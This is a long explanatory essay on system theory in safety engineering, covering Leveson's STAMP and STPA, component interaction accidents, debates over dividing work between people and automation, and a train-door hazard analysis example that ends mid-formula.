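# System theory and human-machine cooperation in safety-critical operation

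## Why safety is treated as a property of the whole system

System theory is the study of how a system's behaviour depends on interactions among its parts, through feedback and levels of control. A system is a set of parts that act on one another and therefore have to be considered together. An airliner and its crew form a system, as do a chemical plant, its operators, the company that employs them and the regulator that inspects the site.

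Safety engineers adopted system theory because their older methods explained some accidents badly. From it they took the view that safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and organisation, not of any one part. Many also concluded that safety-critical work, where a mistake can kill or do great damage, should be designed so that people and machines work in harmony. Engineers have applied this conclusion to cockpits, process plants, cars, ships and driverless taxis. How far system theory supports it depends on the theory's claims, which are more limited than its admirers sometimes suppose.

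### Accidents as chains of failures

The older view treats an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a leading advocate of system theory in safety work, gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts and throws out fragments. Engineers can break this chain by coating the metal, making it thicker, fitting a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, or putting up mesh to catch the fragments. Where they cannot make a part reliable enough, they often add a spare, a practice called redundancy. This approach works well for purely physical failures like this one, as Leveson acknowledges.

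Safety is different from reliability, although the two would be the same if accidents happened only when parts failed. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a single valve on a test bench. The valve's safety can't be tested this way because it depends on what the valve connects to. Similarly, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is less safe in the mall. The two properties can also conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher by then.

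A chain of events also has no natural beginning, so the analyst works backwards from the loss and stops somewhere, often at a person. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged control cables, but the pilot landed the plane. Federal investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

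That case still involved something breaking. For system theory the more important cases are those in which nothing breaks at all.

### A reactor in which every part worked

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) retells an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England that the safety writer Trevor Kletz had described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into the reflux condenser, which removes heat from the reaction by condensing the vapour that rises from it. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. The rule is appealing because a computer that does nothing seems unable to make a disturbed plant worse, and the alarm brings a person to look.

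Events then ran as follows.

1. The computer added catalyst to the reactor.
2. It began to increase the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A signal arrived that indicated a low oil level in a gearbox.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and held every output where it was, including the water flow.
5. The reaction went on producing heat, with too little water to remove it, and the reactor overheated.
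6. The relief valve lifted and the contents of the reactor went into the atmosphere.

None of the parts needed replacing. The computer received the signal and the alarm sounded. The software held its outputs, as its requirements specified, so the water valve stayed where the last command had put it. The relief valve opened under pressure, as it was designed to. The low oil could be considered a fault, but the gearbox did not heat the reactor, and a false signal would have had the same effect as a true one. More reliable parts would not have helped, and a second computer running the same program would have held the water flow constant at the same moment.

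The plant lacked a rule linking the catalyst to the water. Leveson's version requires water to be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. For the programmers, this means the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Such a rule is a safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. Taken literally, the wording is a little too weak, since some water was flowing on the day. The rule has to require enough water for the heat that will follow. If full cooling had been in place before the catalyst went in, the order to freeze everything would have been harmless.

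The designers could have enforced the constraint in software or with a mechanical interlock that holds the catalyst valve shut while the water valve is closed. Either way, they first had to know that the constraint existed, and they could not have learned this by inspecting each valve on its own.

Leveson calls losses of this kind component interaction accidents. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes them as increasingly common. The group attributes this mainly to software. Software does not wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended. It also frees designers from physical limits that used to keep machines simple, so they can easily build systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

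### Emergence and levels of control

The ideas behind this diagnosis are older than industrial computers. In the 1930s and 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on control and communication in engineering, a field he named cybernetics, while Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed similar ideas for biology and proposed to combine them into a general theory of systems. Both were dealing with the limits of the usual scientific method of taking a thing apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. This method works when the pieces behave the same alone as together and their interactions are simple. Statistics works for things like gases, whose parts are so many and so alike that averages describe them well. Organisms, companies and modern plants have too many interactions for piecemeal analysis and too much structure for averages, which system theorists call organised complexity.

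System theory calls a property emergent if it exists only at the level of the whole. A common example is the shape of an apple. Biologists may eventually explain the shape in terms of the apple's cells, but no cell has that shape. The reactor's safety is emergent because it is a relation between two flows, and anyone who looks at both can understand it.

The theory also arranges systems in levels, where each level limits what the level below may do. The reactor's computer limits the valves. Managers limit the operators through procedures and training, and regulators limit the company through rules and inspections. System theorists call all of these controls, using the word much more broadly than in everyday speech to include even a fence or a maintenance schedule.

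### The control loop

Active control runs in a loop. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within limits. It issues a command, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries it out. The process changes in response to both the command and outside disturbances. Sensors measure the result and return it to the controller as feedback. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process, and then uses the updated model to choose the next command.

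Leveson takes four conditions for this kind of control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. A household thermostat meets all four. Its goal is the set temperature, it can switch a heater on and off, its model is little more than the current reading and the fact that the heater warms the room, and it has a sensor. An air traffic controller uses a far larger model for the same purpose.

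The model is always somewhat out of date because actuators respond late, processes react slowly, and sensors take readings only at intervals. It can also be wrong, which is probably why the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander crashed. Its landing legs normally produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had worked from a specification in which such a signal meant touchdown, so the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface.

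The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The captain assumed that the doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, and the crew member responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died. Like the landing program, the captain gave a command that would have been appropriate if his process model had matched the actual state of the process.

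Leveson holds that one control loop can represent both people and software, in the sense that each has a model of the process it controls. A person's process model is called a mental model. Whether it is held in a person's mind or in program variables, the model has to contain the same kinds of information: how the process variables should be related, their current values, and how the process can change. A person who supervises an automatic controller also needs a model of how the automation behaves.

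The shared loop lets an engineer ask the same questions about a pilot and an autopilot, such as what state each assumes the aircraft is in, where that information came from and how old it is. The loop does not imply that people and programs make decisions in the same way. Leveson notes that training, written procedures and experience on the job all shape the rules a human controller follows, and that people adapt those rules over time. Her classification of accident causes therefore adds context as a factor for human controllers.

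### Perrow, Rasmussen and STAMP

Two other lines of work led from general system theory to its present use in safety. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term system accident. He argued that people should expect serious accidents eventually, however hard they try to avoid them, where parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one place spreads quickly to others. In Perrow's cases several failures, often small, combine in a way no one anticipated. Leveson borrows the term but also applies it where nothing has failed, as in the reactor. She is also more hopeful than Perrow about what engineers can do.

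Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who worked for decades at the Risø laboratory, extended the system to include the organisation. His risk management framework runs from government through regulators, company, management and staff down to the hazardous process. People at every level adapt to pressure for lower costs and higher output, and their adjustments gradually move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. At that limit, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour can set off an accident.

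Rasmussen analysed the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as a failure of the whole system. The ferry was not on its usual route, and at high spring tides the crew had to fill the forward ballast tanks to bring the bow down to the loading ramp. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse before the bow doors were closed, which was common practice. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The car deck had no dividers, so vehicles could drive through easily, but water could also flow through it freely. Different people had made the decisions about the ship, the harbour and the timetable, and each decision was reasonable from that person's position.

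Leveson built on the upper levels of this framework. At the lower levels, Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung still described accidents as chains of events, and they treated engineering design as an outside input. Leveson's model, STAMP, uses control loops at every level and has separate hierarchies for a system's development and its operation.

The central claim of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is that accidents happen when the control system does not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or harmful interactions among components, so that the system's behaviour violates a safety constraint. The model's three basic concepts are safety constraints, the hierarchy of controllers that enforces them, and the process models those controllers use. Analysts still consider failures, but they must also ask why the existing controls did not prevent them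 or contain their effects. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), the newest statement of the model, also redefines risk as the power of the controls to enforce the constraints, rather than the probability and severity of failures. A hazard analysis method called STPA gives analysts a procedure for applying the model.

STAMP is so general that it is hard to imagine an accident that would contradict it, since any loss can be described as a constraint that nobody enforced. The 2004 paper makes the more modest claim that system theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. That can be tested by checking whether analysts who use it find dangers that others miss, but Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools were only beginning. STAMP also still requires judgement. Analysts must decide where the system ends and which constraints matter,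 just as they must decide where an event chain starts. The reactor example is still a strong case for STAMP, because the older view explains accidents by failed parts and no part failed there.

### What the theory leaves open

Either a person or a program can be the controller in a control loop. Ashby's four conditions apply to both, and neither emergence nor feedback gives a reason to prefer one to the other. The designers of the reactor could have programmed the missing constraint into the computer, built it into an interlock, or given an operator the job of checking the cooling water at every alarm. System theory requires that the controller they choose can observe the state of the process and act on it in time. It does not require that controller to be a person, so a designer could accept every claim in STAMP and still build a plant with no operators.

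Leveson argues for keeping people because they can revise their process models and ways of working when conditions change or the original design turns out to contain a mistake. But she adds that designers should automate a task when they can work out the control procedure and all future states of the system in advance. Both claims depend on what people and machines are good at, and on how often designers can foresee everything. These are factual questions about operators and technology, and the answers have to come from outside system theory.

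## The argument for designing people and machines to work together

The case for human-machine cooperation combines system theory with factual claims about what people and machines each do well. It has no single founding text, and its supporters word it differently. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, urge designers to ask how people and automation can "get along together". Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call for automation that shows users what it is doing and will do next, and that they can easily redirect. These writers work in human factors, the study of how people use equipment and how to design it to suit them.

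Most versions of the argument share these premises:

1. Safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, and the people who run it are among those parts.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation the system will meet.
3. People and machines have different strengths.
4. Improving the people and the machines separately does not make the combination safe.

The conclusion is that designers should make people and machines cooperate.

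The premise about interactions comes directly from system theory, and the premise about separate improvement largely follows from it. Suppose a plant trains its operators to react faster to a falling temperature and upgrades its automatic controller to do the same. Each is now better at the job, but if neither takes account of the other, both add heat at the same moment and the temperature overshoots. In *Human factors in control*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2023) goes further, arguing that attempts to perfect only the social side or only the technical side create more relationships that nobody designed, and that these may harm performance.

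The premises about foresight and about different strengths are factual claims from outside the theory, and they support some conclusions more strongly than others.

### The design claim and the participation claim

Saying that people and machines should "cooperate" can mean two things. The design claim is that engineers must design and analyse people and machines as one system. The participation claim is that a person should stay active in the operation. Readers can easily mistake one claim for the other, because "cooperate" suggests that both the person and the machine have something to do.

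The design claim depends only on the premises about interactions and separate improvement. It applies wherever people can affect the process, but it does not specify how much they should do. The builders of a driverless metro line can fully satisfy it without putting a driver in the cab, but they have to consider passengers who hold the doors open, technicians who work on the track and staff who restart a stopped train.

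Supporters of the participation claim add that surprises will come and that people handle them better than machines do. But a person who is there to handle surprises is also there the rest of the time, and can make mistakes then. Millot and Vanderhaegen, in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, describe operators as able to prevent or repair an unsafe state, but also to cause one.

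A little algebra makes the gap visible. Let *f* be the share of operations in which the automation alone would cause a loss. Let *r* be the share of those losses that a person would prevent, and *s* the share of the remaining operations that the person would spoil. The person's presence reduces the number of losses only if

*f* × *r* > (1 − *f*) × *s*

If the automation alone would fail once in 1,000 operations and the person would prevent nine in ten of those failures, the person reduces the total number of failures only if they cause fewer than about nine in every 10,000 of the other operations to fail. If the automation would fail only once in 100,000 operations, the limit drops to about nine in a million. So as machines improve, the person has to cause fewer failures to remain useful.

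The formula weights all losses equally, although some are worse than others. Even so, the participation claim also requires the premise that a person's presence improves outcomes on balance. Only evidence from real or simulated operation can establish this, and the answer may differ between a cockpit and a car.

### Rules for dividing the work

If people and machines have different strengths, an obvious rule is to give each task to whichever does it better. The best-known version of this rule dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the report's list of eleven abilities, summarized below.

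| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
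| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Researchers nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his nine co-authors were more cautious than many of their readers. They described only the machines of their day and wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would build machines to do.

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. On the whole, the respondents judged that machines had overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion rather than ability, but machine learning has also given computers a form of inductive reasoning. Of the strengths the list credits to people, only improvisation and judgement remain, and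 an argument for keeping people that rests on either one will no longer hold if machines catch up there too.

In 1962 Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should then be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well. A function would therefore stay in the human column only until someone understood how people perform it.

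A cruder rule is to automate everything that can be automated and leave people the rest. Hollnagel calls this the left-over principle and says its main purpose is efficiency. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard the operator as unreliable, and so try to eliminate the job, still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are likely to be the hardest tasks, and they may not add up to a job a person can do well.

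Hollnagel contrasts both rules with a complementarity principle. Designers who follow it divide work so that operators keep their skills and stay in control of the process. They also give people and machines overlapping roles so that work can move between them as conditions change. Rauffet (2021) notes in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* that someone or something must then have the authority to decide when to move work, a problem that a fixed division avoids.

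In *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hirose (2020) used computer simulations to examine all three rules. Hirose modelled a real air crash to trace how the crew's procedures became less workable as the situation changed while the division of roles stayed fixed. Hirose also modelled steel production to explore why the operators' inherited rules of thumb work, because a plant that leaves people the remaining tasks depends on such unwritten knowledge. The results from a third model, of partly automated driving, suggested that drivers must stay involved. These results favour complementarity, but they are weak evidence for it because Hollnagel, who recommends the principle, also developed the modelling method.

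De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list against its rivals. They argue that theories of complementarity do not give a definite answer on whether to automate a particular task, which also makes them hard to prove wrong. The list does give an answer, and designers have mostly acted in line with it, automating routine work and leaving diagnosis and planning to people.

De Winter and Dodou also found that the 1951 report contained many of the warnings later critics directed at it. Fitts's group urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some manual flying skill. They also wanted operators to have active roles, because activity keeps people alert and aware of the situation. The report is therefore an early source of the participation claim, although it is famous for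 dividing people from machines.

### Why automation changes the task

Critics of Fitts's list mainly object that its use assumes a machine can take over a task from a person without changing anything else. Sarter and colleagues named this assumption the substitution myth in 1997. Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it.

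For example, a pilot who holds an aircraft at a set altitude by hand continuously learns how it is responding. When an autopilot takes over, the pilot gains new tasks, such as entering the altitude and checking that the autopilot has accepted it, and has to learn from the instruments what they used to learn through the controls. The autopilot may hold the altitude more exactly than any pilot could, but comparing how well each holds altitude leaves out these changes in the pilot's job.

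Designers find such effects hard to predict. Hirose draws on Woods and Dekker, who treat a new technology as a hypothesis about how work will change and its designers as, in effect, experimenters. Designers usually learn the result only when people use the system for real work. Developers often leave human factors to the end of a project, when testing is expensive and comes too late to change much.

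De Winter and Dodou reply that the charge is unfair to Fitts, whose list gave a central place to abilities that no machine then had. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because even a correct list compares abilities at a given set of tasks, and automation changes that set. The critics are less convincing when they tell developers to stop asking who does what. Somebody has to decide whether the computer or the operator opens a valve, and the researcher Gavan Lintern has answered that engineers will not take seriously anyone who refuses to address the question. The sensible course is to divide the work provisionally, study the job this leaves the person, and then revise the division.

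### Cooperation as the management of interference

Designers who want people and machines to cooperate need to know what counts as cooperation. The French researchers Jean-Michel Hoc and Patrick Millot proposed a definition that applies to any two agents, human or artificial. They cooperate when each pursues goals and can interfere with the other, and each tries to detect and deal with that interference to make the other's activities easier. Interference can be helpful, as when two agents share a goal, or harmful, as when they need the same resource.

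Under this definition, agents cooperate only where they could interfere with each other. "Harmony" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since two machines that never affect each other can run smoothly without cooperating.

Know-how is an agent's ability to do the task itself. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to manage interference and help the other agent reach its goals. Rauffet divides it into an internal side, a working model of the other agent's intentions and needs, and an external side, observing the other agent and communicating with it. The computer at the English batch reactor had know-how, since it could run the valves, but very little know-how-to-cooperate. It held the cooling water flow constant when it alerted the operators, which gave them a second urgent problem to deal with.

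Millot and Vanderhaegen report an experiment by researchers at the University of Valenciennes that gives some idea of what cooperation can achieve. Fifteen air traffic controllers, nine of them experts, handled heavy traffic in which 54 conflicts arose between aircraft. A support program could detect every conflict but resolve only those between two planes. The controllers worked once without the program, once choosing which conflicts to hand over to it, and once with the program making that choice based on how demanding the work was.

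| | No program | Controller divides the work | Program divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers' conflicts that they detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Detected conflicts that they handled correctly | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Both combined | 73% | 85% | 92% |

Both forms of cooperation beat the controllers working alone, which supports the design claim. But the controllers did best when they had no say in how the conflicts were divided and could not change the division afterwards. The percentages cover only the conflicts that fell to the controllers, so part of the gain may reflect a lighter load. The program could not resolve every conflict, so the researchers had no fully automatic condition for comparison. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a controller improves on a machine that can do the whole job.

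### Joint cognitive systems

Hoc and Millot start with two agents and ask how they affect each other, whereas Hollnagel and David Woods start with the pair as a whole. In the books that Bade (2008) discusses in *Cognitive systems*, Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to keep order in what it controls. A joint cognitive system is a combination, such as a person with a tool, that analysts study as a single unit. Hollnagel and Woods speak of its "co-agency" because they are interested in what the combination achieves and whether it stays in control.

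In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter explains that a person using a machine is a joint cognitive system, as are two people working together. One person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one. The analyst sets the system's boundary according to the purpose of the study. Pilots and their cockpit automation, for example, form one joint system, which is part of a larger one that includes air traffic control.

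The idea leads to a distinction between two ways a machine can help an operator. It can amplify what the operator does, as a good tool does, or it can interpret the process for the operator, who then sees only what the machine presents. Hollnagel and Woods prefer amplification and warn that operators are more likely to use an interface as an interpreter as it becomes more sophisticated. Operators' understanding of the process may then be shallow and fail once the display no longer matches it.

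As an argument for human participation, though, the concept of a joint human-machine system is circular, because such a system includes a person by definition. The definition doesn't imply that the system will control a process better than a machine alone.

### Ashby's law and unforeseen situations

A better argument might come from the law of requisite variety, which Ross Ashby, the source of the four conditions for control, also formulated. Variety is the number of different states something can take. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

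V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) the variety left in the quantities the controller is trying to hold steady. K is buffering, the passive protection that absorbs disturbances before anyone has to respond. The formula subtracts because it measures variety on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a process faces 64 possible disturbances, each needing a different response, but its controller has only eight responses. In base-2 logarithms, the variety of disturbances, V(D), is 6 and the variety of responses, V(R), is 3. Without buffering, the variety of outcomes, V(E), is then at least 3, so the controller can at best reduce the outcomes to eight, when the operators want one. One unit of buffering lowers that minimum to four outcomes. The reactor's computer was an extreme case because it had the same response to every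 fault.

The law partly supports the premise about unforeseen situations. A controller with a fixed set of responses will fail if enough disturbances require responses outside that set. A person can add responses, and Hollnagel and Woods use the law in a similar way when they write that a tool supplements the variety of its operator. However, the law does not depend on where the variety comes from. More capable software also adds responses, as does a second machine of a different design.

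It also sets only a minimum number of possible responses, and meeting that minimum does not guarantee a good one. An operator with a hundred possible responses may choose the wrong one, or choose the right one too late. A supervisor whose only control is a stop button adds just one response. Advocates of meaningful human control therefore ask that the person also have authority, information, time and the means to act.

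Buffering further weakens the case for a person. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, because that version leaves out the buffering term, K. The site's example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, making its random movements more or less frequent. Engineers can similarly enlarge a reserve of cooling water or lower a speed limit, which makes many different surprises harmless without anyone having to identify them. Neither people nor programs can prepare for an unlimited range of disturbances.

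### Constraints or adaptation

Supporters of the systems view disagree about how to respond to this limit on foresight. Leveson puts enforced safety constraints first, while Hollnagel puts more weight on people's ability to adapt. In a 2014 book, he called conventional practice "Safety-I", which concentrates on what goes wrong, and proposed "Safety-II", which also studies how everyday work goes right.

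Hollnagel argues that designers and managers can never fully specify the conditions of work, and that time, staff and information are often short. People therefore have to adjust what they do, and can do so only approximately. These adjustments are why work usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails. In his example from air traffic control, a clearance takes 4.7 seconds in the standard wording and 3 seconds in the clipped form that controllers actually use. With about 14 transmissions for each arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. A manager who strictly enforced the standard wording might find that the airport could no longer handle its traffic.

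Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I is a straw man. In 40 years of safety engineering, she had never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything, and engineers routinely talk of "unknown unknowns". They also do not expect operators to behave like machines, and many designs and standards assume that operators will notice and correct equipment faults. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it resembles the practice of industries that have many accidents and blame them on their operators. Leveson also wants resilience, but thinks that engineers must build it into the whole system instead of relying almost entirely on operators.

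Engineers may admit that they cannot foresee everything and still spend most of their effort on reducing variation through training, design and automation. Drawing on his account of ordinary work, Hollnagel argues that this effort rests on a false analogy between people and machines and can remove the flexibility that makes the system work.

Leveson is more convincing about what engineers believe, since Hollnagel offers little evidence that anyone holds the views he attacks. Hollnagel is right that people fill gaps in the design every day, and no list of constraints will include the ones nobody has thought of. But if, as he argues, the same kind of adjustment produces both success and failure, designers need some way to tell which adjustments to allow. The first officer's early return to the wheelhouse on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was one such adjustment. A rule against sailing with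 open doors, backed by an indicator light, would have left the crew free to adapt in other ways. Adaptation is safest within such limits, so Leveson's approach has to come first in design, even though it can never be complete.

### Recent rules for joint activity

The latest attempt to turn cooperation into practical advice is *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025), which offers fourteen rules of thumb, mainly for displays. The researchers derived a first set of requirements from 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried these out on five designs, and thirteen others then used a revised set to assess two technologies each, after which the researchers revised the set again.

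Several of the rules deal with what a person needs to know about the machine. A display should show which mode the automation is in and what would make it switch, and it should let users predict what the automation will do next. The most demanding rule covers a machine that misinterprets its surroundings and gives no sign of the error. If mud covers a driverless car's sensors, for example, its software may detect obstacles that aren't there. The software cannot reliably report such an error, so the display has to show the software's interpretation next to other information about the road so that a person can notice the mismatch. This works only if the other information doesn't come from the same muddy sensors.

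Other rules directly concern participation. Users should be able to take a larger or smaller part in the work as the situation requires, and the rest of their workload must leave them time to do so. The "defer to people" rule requires that users can always take full control. In discussing this rule, Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to override it.

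The practitioners' comments helped make the rules clear and usable, but they are not evidence that displays built on those rules prevent errors. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests in practice. The rule of deference also fits poorly with the Valenciennes experiment, in which controllers performed best when they could not override the division of work.

Its justification, however, is mainly about responsibility rather than performance. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people are responsible for what the system does, even while the automation is in control, and so must be able to direct it. This argument for participation does not depend on whether a person's presence reduces accidents. It rests on a judgement about fairness, which could equally support a different arrangement. If a process moves too fast for any operator to intervene, a company can leave the operator out and accept responsibility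 for the machine.

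## How a human-machine control loop is analysed for hazards

Engineers who accept the design claim can apply it with STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. The usual manual, the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), divides the work into four steps.

| Step | What analysts start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | What the people with a stake in the system want to protect | Losses, hazards and safety constraints |
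| 2. Draw the control structure | The constraints, and knowledge of who or what controls what | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
| 3. Find unsafe control actions | The commands in the diagram, and the hazards | A list of dangerous commands, and a constraint for each controller |
| 4. Find loss scenarios | The dangerous commands, and the diagram with sensors and actuators added | Causes, and from them requirements, design changes and tests |

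Thomas illustrates the method with the automatic doors of a train, and adding an attendant makes the example a human-machine system. Suppose a computer, the door controller, runs the doors of a metro train in normal service. An attendant on board can use a manual override panel to open or close all the doors directly.

### Losses and hazards

A loss can involve anything the stakeholders value, including money or reputation. Thomas considers three kinds of harm to people: falling out of the train, being hit by a closing door, and being trapped on board in an emergency. They correspond to three hazards:

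- **H-1:** The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- **H-2:** The doors open when the train is not stopped at a platform.
- **H-3:** People on board cannot get out in an emergency.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst case. If the doors open in an empty car between stations, nobody gets hurt, but H-2 has still occurred. Engineers work on the hazard because they can control it, whereas they can't control whether a passenger is leaning on the door.

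Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep individual parts out of the list of hazards. "Door motor failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts there will tend to overlook hazards that arise while the motor is working perfectly. They also suggest merging hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

Analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint that rules it out, such as a requirement that the doors open only when the train has stopped at a platform. They can add constraints for what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway, such as braking if a door opens while the train is moving.

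The choice of losses affects every later step of the analysis. Thomas's list does not include delay, so doors that stay closed at an ordinary stop count as harmless. A metro company that treats missed stops as losses will get a longer list of dangerous commands for the same train.

### The control structure

In the diagram, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The attendant is at the top, the door controller is in the middle, and the doors are at the bottom. One arrow runs from the attendant to the controller, because the attendant can switch the controller off. Another runs from the attendant straight to the doors, for the override. An arrow means only that one part has a way to command another, which may not receive the command or obey it.

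To find out what feedback each controller needs, analysts list its responsibilities and then what it has to know to carry them out.

| Controller | Responsibility | What it has to know | Feedback in this design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door controller | Keep the doors closed except at a platform | Speed and position | Wheel sensors and a position sensor |
| Door controller | Reopen doors that close on someone | Whether the doorway is clear | Pressure sensors in the door edges |
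| Attendant | Open the doors if the controller wrongly keeps them closed | Position of the whole train, and whether the controller is working | A light for "doors closed", and the view from one window |
| Attendant | Get people out in an emergency | Where the danger is, and whether it is safe outside | A smoke alarm, and a radio to the control centre |

The third row already contains a flaw, because the attendant is supposed to correct the controller but has less information than the controller does. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose problems of this kind. Two controllers can also send conflicting commands to the same doors, another problem they mention, and the designers have to decide which command takes priority.

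### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. The command "open doors" can be unsafe in all four ways.

| Problem with the command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No open command comes when passengers have to evacuate | H-3 |
| Missing | The doors have closed on a passenger, and no command comes to reopen them | H-1 |
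| Given | The command comes while the train is between stations | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The command comes just before the train stops | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The command comes several minutes after a fire starts | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | In an evacuation, the command ends before the doors are wide enough to get through | H-3 |

Duration matters only for a command that continues over time, so analysts can leave out the last row if a single pulse opens the doors fully.

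Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete, but analysts can still overlook situations that belong to them. The handbook therefore adds prompts, such as whether a command could have the wrong strength or direction. For example, a correctly timed command to open a train's doors is dangerous if it opens them on the side facing the tracks.

Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. For example, the door controller (source) gives (type) the open command (action) while the train is moving (context), which leads to H-2. Thomas gives the first four parts a formal notation, so that a program can generate every combination and engineers only have to remove the harmless ones. Reversing an entry turns it into a constraint on the controller, in this case that it must not give the open command while the train is moving.

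### Twelve contexts for one command

The hazards also determine which facts belong in the context. For the doors, these are the state of the train (moving, stopped at a platform or stopped elsewhere), whether there is an emergency, and whether the doorway is clear or blocked (the doors have closed on someone). Together they give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. The table marks a hazard wherever the hazard's wording applies.

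| Train | Emergency | Doorway | Hazard if the doors open | Hazard if they stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Clear | H-2 | None |
| Moving | No | Blocked | H-2 | H-1 |
| Moving | Yes | Clear | H-2 | H-3 |
| Moving | Yes | Blocked | H-2 | H-1, H-3 |
| At a platform | No | Clear | None | None |
| At a platform | No | Blocked | None | H-1 |
| At a platform | Yes | Clear | None | H-3 |
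| At a platform | Yes | Blocked | None | H-1, H-3 |
| Stopped elsewhere | No | Clear | H-2 | None |
| Stopped elsewhere | No | Blocked | H-2 | H-1 |
| Stopped elsewhere | Yes | Clear | H-2 | H-3 |
| Stopped elsewhere | Yes | Blocked | H-2 | H-1, H-3 |

An ordinary stop at a platform with a clear doorway is the only context in which nothing the controller does is hazardous. In six contexts, opening the doors and not opening them are both hazardous. For example, if a train is on fire in a tunnel, the controller cannot follow both "never open away from a platform" and "let people out of a burning train".

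Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. Let HP(*H*, *C*) mean that giving the command in context *C* causes hazard *H*, and let HNP(*H*, *C*) mean that withholding it does. A safe rule for the controller exists only if, for every context and every pair of hazards,

HP(*H*₁, *C*) ⇒ ¬HNP(*H*₂, *C*)

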